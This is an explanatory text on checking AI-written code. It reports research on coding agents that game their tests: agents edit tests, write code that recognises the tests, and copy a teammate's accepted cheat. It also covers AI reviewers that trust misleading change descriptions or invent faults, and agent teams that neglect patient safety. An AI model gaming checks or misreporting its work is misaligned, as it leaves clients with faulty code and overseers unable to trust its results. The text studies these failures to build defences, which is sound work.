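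Whether agents cheat also depends on the rule for accepting work and on what they see of each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. When agents share a code repository, it may therefore be safer to remove a rejected cheat from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning.

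### Tests that inherit a fault from the code

Even without pressure to pass, faulty code can satisfy a check if the code and its tests share a misreading, and a separate test writer can pick up that misreading by reading the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) cites a follow-up to work by Konstantinou and colleagues. In that follow-up, which used small functions, tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, which lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%. Haeri and Ghelichi's smaller experiment with short task descriptions suggested the same effect.

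Charoosaei and colleagues then studied what happens to such tests as a project develops. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not detect. They gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and allowed it up to six rounds to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

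The researchers ran each finished test on both the faulty code and the correct code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

Many tools keep a generated test only if it passes on the current code, on the assumption that the code is right. When the code is faulty, this common rule makes the problem worse by discarding every test that reveals the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the fault-revealing tests only because they kept those that still failed after the six rounds.

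After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still passed only on the faulty code. The researchers also combined faults from many changes in a single copy of each project. SciPy accumulated an average of 23 faults, and generated tests still protected 20 of them at the end. Across the three projects, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults.

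When someone corrects such a fault, the generated test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the correction broke something or the test was wrong. The experiment assumed that developers accept generated tests without reading them, and it used planted faults chosen because existing tests missed them. The percentages could be much lower in a project where people check the expected values.

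### Code admitted on its own tests

Some systems generate many programs together with tests and keep the programs that pass their own tests, for example to train another model. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) counts how often this filter keeps incorrect programs and how often it rejects correct ones. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, each made four attempts at each of 64 short programming tasks, 512 in total. Each attempt had to contain a function and at least three tests of it. The filter kept an attempt if the function had the right form and passed its own tests. The researchers then ran a separate, much larger test suite on the functions.

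| | Passed the separate suite | Did not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted by its own tests | 346 | 24 | 370 |
| Excluded | 111 | 31 | 142 |
| Total | 457 | 55 | 512 |

Screening with the self-written tests reduced the share of bad attempts from 10.7% to 6.5%, so the tests were somewhat informative. But the screen let through 24 of the 55 bad attempts and rejected 111 good ones, almost a quarter of the attempts that passed the separate suite.

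Some attempts were excluded because of a file name rather than the behaviour of the code. The prompt did not give a name for the file containing the function, and some tests tried to import it under a name that did not exist. When Usami and colleagues supplied the missing names, the number of good attempts excluded fell from 111 to 77, and one more bad attempt was accepted. They also examined a sample of the other rejections and found that the expected results in some tests disagreed with the reference solution.

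Rejecting good programs may be acceptable when it is easy to try again, but it does more harm when the producer responds to the failed test by changing correct code.

### When hidden tests demand too much

Hidden tests can also be wrong, and then correct code fails. Sion and April found a case in a pilot on 20 tasks from two public benchmarks. The agent's program passed the hidden tests on 19 tasks. On the other task, the hidden tests used a negative number for an input called k, which the task description did not say how to handle. This one task produced a 10-point evaluation gap on its benchmark, although the agent had not broken any stated requirement.

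Such a test also distorts comparisons between models. An agent that reads the description carefully and makes a reasonable choice may fail, while one that saw the published solution in training can pass by reproducing its behavior. When the test contradicts the description, as in *ImpossibleBench*, a pass counts against the agent because passing requires violating the description.

Benchmark designers usually run their tests on a reference solution, as Zhao and colleagues did for all 30 of their tasks. This shows that a program can pass every test, but not that the specification requires the behavior being tested. If the reference solution happens to accept a negative k, a test that requires this will look valid even if the specification doesn't require it.

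Running the tests on several independently written solutions is more informative, because their authors may have settled the open point differently. This could have revealed Sion and April's problem, and it is how Liang and colleagues found their invalid test inputs. But solutions can also disagree on a valid test. The two reviewers in that study jointly judged 3.6% of the disputed inputs valid, which means that an accepted solution had probably mishandled a legitimate case.

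A reviewer can also compare each test with the specification. In their main experiment, Sion and April had a separate model review every hidden suite in the two services that other models had written. A program also searched these suites for error codes that the specification did not mention and for tests that accessed the code's internals instead of its public interface. A test that fails either check may require something the producer could not have known.

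The software that runs the tests can also cause false rejects. Sion and April initially counted 323 of their verifiers' tests as invalid, then discovered that 282 had failed because their own program called the tests without the necessary arguments.

### Hidden tests and tests the producer cannot edit

Hiding the tests from agents is the most direct defence against their fitting code to them. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, this cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but it also reduced the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback.

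Making the tests read-only is a compromise. Zhong and colleagues found that it restored the agents' success on solvable tasks and stopped test edits from counting. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Other models could still read the tests and write code that recognised them. A client can combine read-only and hidden tests by giving the agent one suite to work with and keeping another for the final decision.

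Hidden tests are still a finite list, so Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap does not prove a program correct. They also lose value with use. If the client reports the hidden score after every attempt and the agent keeps the best version, the agent is optimizing for the hidden tests too.

An agent may also find the answer elsewhere. NIST, the American standards institute, reviewed records of agents taking tests and uses the term *solution contamination* for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation. For instance, if a benchmark task comes from a public project, the accepted fix may be online. Hiding the test file does not prevent this, so the tester also has to restrict network access or use a task whose solution nobody has published.

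A failed hidden test shows that something is wrong but not whether the producer cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on contest problems and found that hidden tests added very little, while a model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. A client who only needs working code should reject a failing program either way, so whether the producer cheated matters more when the client is deciding how far to trust its other work.

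### Tests written before the code

A test written before the code cannot have copied the code's faults. Sion and April recommend that the verifier write tests from the specification and the program's public interface, and that nobody change those tests once the verifier has seen the code. The verifier may add tests later, such as tests for unusual inputs that the code handles separately.

This defence does not prevent a misreading that the test writer makes independently. It also makes mistakes in the tests harder to notice, because there is no program to run them on. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of the tests that the small model Gemma 3.3 wrote from descriptions of difficult tasks were valid. For a larger Qwen coding model on another set of tasks, the figure was 54% to 73%.

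Much of the difficulty in writing a test is working out the expected result. Liang and colleagues had two small models write complete tests for contest problems. On one set of problems, for inputs where several accepted programs agreed, the models' expected outputs matched the programs' answer only 28% and 50% of the time. The *TestSuiteBench* experiment showed that current agents do much better when they have detailed specifications.

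Taherkhani and colleagues reduce the number of bad tests in two steps. The model first writes a scenario without an expected result, then fills in the result several times, and the most common version becomes the test. The model then writes several candidate programs, and the method selects one using a score based on how many tests it passes and how many of the other programs behave the same way. It discards any test that the selected program fails. The method raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%. It filters out occasional errors well, but if most of the model's attempts contain the same misreading, the wrong program will pass the wrong tests and the method will keep both.

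### Counterexamples instead of test code

A producer needs some information about a failure to fix it. Sion and April suggest withholding the test itself and giving the producer a counterexample, which consists of the input, the output its program returned and the requirement that this output violates. For the invoice function, the report might list an invoice with two lines of 0.05 euros, the returned total of 0.12 and the requirement that tax be rounded once per invoice. The producer does not learn what other invoices the suite contains. The verifier does not propose a fix, because a verifier that repairs the code becomes a second producer.

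A producer can object to a failed check if it is told the requirement, but an agent that sees only "test 14 failed" has no basis for an objection. In Sion and April's experiment, the producer could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification, and one such objection described the defect in the testing software that had caused the 282 failures.

The producer can still fix only the reported case, for example by adding a special rule for two lines of 0.05. So the verifier has to check each repair on new inputs that test the same requirement, such as two lines of 0.15 or seven lines of 0.05. Sion and April also limit the exchange to three rounds, after which the report lists the requirement as violated.

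### Mutation testing

None of these defences shows whether a test suite covers enough. *Mutation testing* measures this by planting small faults in copies of a program and counting how many the tests catch. Each altered copy is a *mutant*. A mutant is "killed" if it makes at least one test fail; otherwise it "survives". The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the invoice function is correct and has three tests. One line of 1.00 euro should give 1.10, lines of 2.00 and 3.00 should give 5.50, and three lines of 1.00 should give 3.30. A tester plants five faults, one at a time.

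| Planted fault | Three original tests | With a fourth test |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate of 1% instead of 10% | Caught | Caught |
| Tax subtracted instead of added | Caught | Caught |
| Last line of the invoice left out | Caught | Caught |
| Halves rounded down instead of up | Missed | Caught |
| Tax rounded on every line | Missed | Caught |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%, even though the three tests run every line of the function. In all three, the tax comes to a whole number of cents, so rounding never changes the result. The two surviving mutants show that the tests lack a case where rounding matters. A fourth test with three lines of 1.05 and an expected total of 3.47 raises the score to 100%, because the two mutants return 3.46 and 3.48.

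Some mutants are impossible to kill. If a planted change makes the function add the lines in reverse order, the total stays the same, so the change is not a fault. No general procedure can identify all such *equivalent mutants*. To exclude them, Charoosaei and colleagues kept only mutants for which a model could write a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant.

A test suite's score for rejecting incorrect code must be paired with a check that the suite accepts correct code. Liang and colleagues point out that a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program, which would give a useless suite a perfect score.

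Mutation testing also doesn't reveal a misreading shared by the code and its tests. Suppose the producer's function rounds on every line and its fourth test expects 3.48. A tester who plants faults in this function might change it to round once per invoice. That mutant returns 3.47, so the test fails and the tester counts the fault as caught. The suite can score 100% even though it rejects the only version the client would accept.

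Sion and April cite research in which a test suite's ability to catch mutants, which are deliberately planted faults, correlated with its ability to catch real ones. Among suites of the same size, code coverage predicted that ability only weakly. They caution that planted faults may not resemble the mistakes coding agents make. A typical mutant changes one operator or value, but the *SpecBench* database failed because its separate routines had no common design, and no single-line change would imitate that.

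## How a second model checks code when no oracle settles the question

The database in *SpecBench* passed every visible test, but anyone who read its code could have seen that its routines shared no record of the columns. A second model can do this reading. An *adversarial agent* is a model, separate from the producer, whose task is to show that the code is wrong. Its verdict rests on its own judgement unless it can back a finding with evidence that other people can check.

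### One review, step by step

UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides, describes a procedure in which one company's coding agent reviews the work of another's, for example Claude Code checking a change by Codex. For the invoice function, it would go like this:

1. A script records the change exactly as it stands, together with an instruction on what to inspect and what counts as acceptable. Here the instruction includes the client's rule to round the tax once per invoice.
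2. The reviewer starts in a fresh context. It can read the recorded change and the rest of the code but cannot edit anything, and it does not see the producer's conversation or diagnosis.
3. The reviewer returns a numbered list of findings. Each one gives a location, the failure, the action required and a severity, from "blocker" down to "nit".
4. The producer answers every finding exactly once. It can fix the fault, investigate further, acknowledge a minor point or push back with evidence.
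5. The reviewer checks these answers in another round, using a new record of the change.
6. The exchange stops after a fixed number of rounds. If a blocker is still in dispute, a person decides it.

Only the producer edits the code, as in Sion and April's procedure. The producer can reject a finding. In one example from the slides, the reviewer complains that no test covers two customers with the same user number. The producer points to an existing test that does, and adds that this test fails on the old code. The reviewer can confirm both points in the next round.

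A reviewer's instructions are usually narrow. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tell the reviewer to report only bugs, edge cases and logic errors, to ignore style, and to cite lines or snippets of code. The review must end with either an approval or a one-line summary of the worst problem.

### Reviewer, test writer, attacker and judge

People use "AI review" for several jobs that produce different kinds of evidence.

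| Role | What it works from | What it returns | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The change, the surrounding code and perhaps the specification | A list of findings | Its reading of the code, unless a finding comes with evidence |
| Test writer | The specification and the program's public interface | Tests with expected results | The specification, if the test writer understood it |
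| Attacker | The running program and its requirements | An input on which the program breaks a requirement | The run and the requirement |
| Judge | The arguments of two other models | A decision for one side | Its opinion of the arguments |

A reviewer of the invoice function might notice that the rounding happens inside the loop over the lines. A test writer who has never seen the loop would calculate the expected result, 3.47, from the rule. An attacker would try different invoices until it found that two lines of 0.05 euros produced 0.12. A judge might have to choose between a producer that defends per-line rounding as normal practice and an opponent that cites the contract.

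The judge is the furthest from the code, so a confident but wrong argument can sway it. Qiu and Gill cite earlier research in which debates between models were sensitive to prompt wording and sometimes did no better than methods that used less compute and no debate.

### Faults that anyone can reproduce

Suppose the reviewer reports that three lines of 1.05 euros give a total of 3.48 when the total should be 3.47. Anyone can run the function on this invoice. If it returns 3.48, that settles what the function does, regardless of how careless the reviewer was or which model the reviewer ran on.

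Whether 3.48 is wrong depends on the contract or, if the contract doesn't say when to round, on the client, so running the code cannot settle it. The counterexample is still useful because it turns a general worry about rounding into a question the client can answer in a minute. The UT Austin procedure has a separate class of finding for cases where the requested goal or an underlying assumption is wrong, and leaves those decisions to a person.

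A finding such as "this function rounds too early" doesn't include an input that triggers the error, so someone has to construct an invoice that shows it. For other faults, the counterexample is a sequence of actions, such as logging in as one customer and opening another customer's invoice.

When a reviewer reports that it found no faults, the client has nothing to run to check that report. The reviewer could give the same report after trying thoroughly to break the code or after glancing at one file. The report's value depends on how often the reviewer catches real faults. Suppose a reviewer that never objects to correct code checks 100 invoice functions, 20 of them faulty. If it catches 80% of the faulty functions, it approves 84 functions, of which 4 (about 5%) are faulty. If it catches only a third, it approves about 93, of which about 13 (14%) are faulty.

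### How many faults reviewers find

OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer as part of its Codex models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checks every *pull request* (a proposed change to a shared codebase) at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

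These figures measure how often developers act on the comments, not how often the comments are right. A developer may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a good one. The figures also don't cover faults in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Benchmarks can count missed faults because they use code changes whose faults are already known. They usually report *recall*, the share of the known faults that the reviewer finds, and *precision*, the share of its comments that are right. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents 1,800 review tasks from 100 code repositories. A bug counted as caught only if the agent's first five comments on the change included it. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before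 merging a change and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is impressive because those bugs had got past whatever checks came before the merge. The benchmark does not include bugs that nobody has found yet.

Results for security faults vary more. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight frontier models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. The software directing the model also affected recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the agent abstained, while Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

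In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects. Two of the three review systems tested could not run code or use tools, which may explain part of the difference in results. The third, Google's Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but detected 8.1% of the known defects, so the usefulness of a reviewer's comments is a poor guide to what it misses. A developer who saw only the comments would probably trust it too much. The researchers recommend testing a review agent on known defects before relying on it.

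### Adding a critic of the review

Qiu and Gill's protocol, also called Adversarial Review, adds a third agent to check the review. The main agent writes the code, and a reviewer reports faults in it. A critic in a fresh context then checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds, while the code stays unchanged. Once they agree, the main agent revises the code and the process starts again. If they agree immediately that there are no faults, the protocol accepts the code.

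The table compares this protocol with simpler ones on 105 programming problems, 57 of them hard. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

| Method | Number of agents | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
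| Three reviewers and a chief reviewer (MARS) | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding a separate reviewer alone made almost no difference. Qiu and Gill credit the improvement in the last row to how the reviewer and critic interact. But Adversarial Review let the main agent revise its code repeatedly, while the methods with one or two reviewers allowed only one revision, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Adversarial Review's lead over MARS is also only about five problems.

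Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the agent without review. In one issue, clearing a plot in matplotlib also wiped the settings that hid some of its labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards, and their fixes failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it, and the main agent then corrected the step that wiped the settings.

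### Invented faults

A reviewer told to find faults may report some that don't exist. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a test on 200 pull requests in which Claude Code, in one configuration, left 4,580 comments, or about 23 per pull request. It found 28.9% of the known issues, but only 7.23% of its comments, about 1 in 14, were right.

*OpenCodeReview* addresses this with a separate step that deletes any comment the changed code contradicts. With this filter, the system made 465 to 1,096 comments, depending on the model, and 25.2% to 37.8% of them were right. The best configuration found 20.0% of the known issues, fewer than the reviewer that made more comments. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. In *CR-Bench-v2*, adding a self-reflection step improved both the detection rate and the usefulness of the comments for every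 model tested.

OpenAI accepts lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the expected value of showing a finding to a developer as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verify − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. As an invented example, suppose that catching a real fault saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, its value is 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. A counterexample helps in two ways, because it makes the finding more likely to be correct and cheaper to check.

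A reviewer can also invent a requirement. One of Qiu and Gill's tasks was to add a header-row option to a function that writes tables in the astronomy library astropy. The agent without review did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the task, and the main agent made extra changes that caused the hidden tests to fail. Running the code could have shown what happens in that case, but not whether the task required handling it. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks whether each finding is within scope, but they have not tested one.

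### Agreement without examination

Two models that have to reach a joint verdict may agree on one without checking it. Qiu and Gill noticed this when they compared the Adversarial Review protocol's reviews of 100 real pull requests with human reviewers' comments. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. The protocol's original version scored 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495.

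In one case the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed was a real bug. The reviewer dismissed the concern without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another case the reviewer listed one real bug and several doubtful ones. The critic agreed with all of them and added another, and the model that scored the reviews counted three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

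To prevent this, Qiu and Gill changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts the finding, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug, then keep or drop the finding accordingly. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared.

The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. Qiu and Gill found the failures and tested the new prompts on the same 100 pull requests, so the prompts may suit those cases better than others. Two reviewers working independently scored 0.503, which is not much lower. The scoring may also penalise a valid comment that no human reviewer made.

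### Deference to the producer's explanation

A producer usually describes its change, and a reviewer may believe the description. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports cases in which review agents trusted misleading descriptions of pull requests. If the producer writes that the invoice function "rounds tax as the contract requires", a reviewer that trusts this may never test the function on an invoice.

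There is little evidence that withholding the explanation helps, though UT Austin recommends it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. A model that reviewed the work in a fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% when it reviewed in the session that had produced the work, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fresh session also lacked the original request as well as the conversation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding the explanation.

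Withholding the requirements too is riskier. A reviewer of the invoice function needs the client's rounding rule, because without it 3.48 looks as reasonable as 3.47. In Song's experiment, also withholding the requirements raised the scores of two weaker reviewers from other companies by 2.2 and 3.0 points and left the strongest one's almost unchanged, but Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

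Letting the reviewer run the code has better support. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. However, a model that can run code may not do so often. The Claude Opus 5 agent that led the 1,800-task benchmark executed code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching.

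### Rounds that add noise

In an earlier experiment that Song summarises, a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. Song attributes this to the model building on its own earlier mistakes. The figure deserves some caution, because another result from Song's earlier work, the advantage of a fresh session, was no longer statistically significant when Song reanalysed the data.

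Reviewers also have trouble tracking a fault as the code changes. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on reviews that ran over several rounds of discussion and revision. Two existing review methods had consistently low recall, especially for defects whose evidence emerged across rounds.

The usual remedy is to limit the number of rounds. Qiu and Gill allow five exchanges between reviewer and critic, and UT Austin sends unresolved blockers to a person. A limit contains the cost, but none of these experiments compared reviews with and without one, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Qiu and Gill's results suggest that further rounds can help when the code has changed or someone has brought new evidence since the last round.

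### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding reviewers can also make each agent less likely to act, because it can assume another agent is responsible. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect by giving the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

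One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

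Teams tended to make worse choices for the patients than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour in a team on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

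Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and a group chat helped only with some models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the recommender, the teams came within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The safety lead alone worked less consistently, and the document alone helped only modestly.

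To find out why, the researchers had a model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but it is only a correlation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

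The study measured how agents balance conflicting goals, not how many bugs they catch, and it used only Anthropic models. But a team that reviews an invoice system part by part could fail in a similar way, with each reviewer approving its own part and none running an invoice through the whole system.

### Judgement when there is nothing to run

Some findings, such as a complaint that a design will be hard to maintain, can't be confirmed with a counterexample. Research proposals are similarly hard to check, since nobody can run one to see whether it is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge them. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other.

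Even experts found this hard. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, barely above chance. For the 92 selected pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of these pairs, and almost every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

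More thinking improved Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models tested. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues averaged results over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of them. Some models used the examples to learn which techniques particular researchers liked instead of what makes a proposal good.

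One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers did have only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions began.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* on a rerun that found that, with a shortcut removed, scores were declining over time and OpenAI's models had fallen below chance. Mowshowitz suggests that this may reflect a different philosophy of research, since the "right" answers are partly opinion. Whether code is easy to maintain can also be partly a matter of opinion, and then a model can grade the code usefully only after the client has said what sort of code they want.

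## How far two models make the same mistakes

A second model's approval of the invoice function is useful only if that model would have caught faults that the producer missed. If both misread the rounding rule in the same way, the second model approves the function and the client gets a wrong total. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when some hoped to build reliable systems by combining several imperfect programs.

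Their method, *N-version programming*, dates from 1978. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Independence would also make testing easier, because a tester could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and trust every answer they agreed on.

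### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

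Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The number to expect by chance follows from the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails), where P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 127 of a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

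The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so habits learned from the same teachers don't alone explain them. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison with limited precision. The cosines of 0° and 1° differ by only 0.00015, so different angles could look equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but other students checked only one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second did.

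Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. About half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Compilers and tests may also remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving the shared faults behind.

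The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other problems. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. Shape of Code reports that later studies replicated the finding, though the share of common faults varied.

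### The same experiment with coding agents

In the 1980s, 27 people wrote the 27 programs, but coding agents can now write that many cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agents running on 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. The researchers ran these 48 on a million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

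More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That is a smaller excess than in 1986, but the comparison is a little misleading because about three quarters of the expected 115 involve a single poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincidences, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The Rust and Python programs each had 419 as well. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from two different agents.

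Most of this overlap comes from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains the points, but many calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. A tester who compared two of these programs would see both give the same wrong result.

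A few other faults arose because the specification does not specify which of two equivalent methods to use for measuring an angle. The methods give different results in borderline cases because the comparison has limited precision.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
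| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting does reduce failures, but more than half of the average number of failures per program comes from the one poor program, which a vote easily overrules. If the 48 programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have failed, on average, on less than one of the million inputs. When two of the three programs share the circle error, they also outvote the one that is right. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first tests failed on any of the million inputs, so a client who happened to choose one of those would have gained nothing from a vote.

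### Voting among twelve older models

A wider study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains. Twelve models, most of them small or dating from 2025 or earlier, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among three or five of the rest. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

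Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with a calculation of how much voting would have added if the same programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 0.43 of the calculated gain when three programs voted and 0.44 when five did. The table shows how this fraction depends on what the programs have in common.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
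| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

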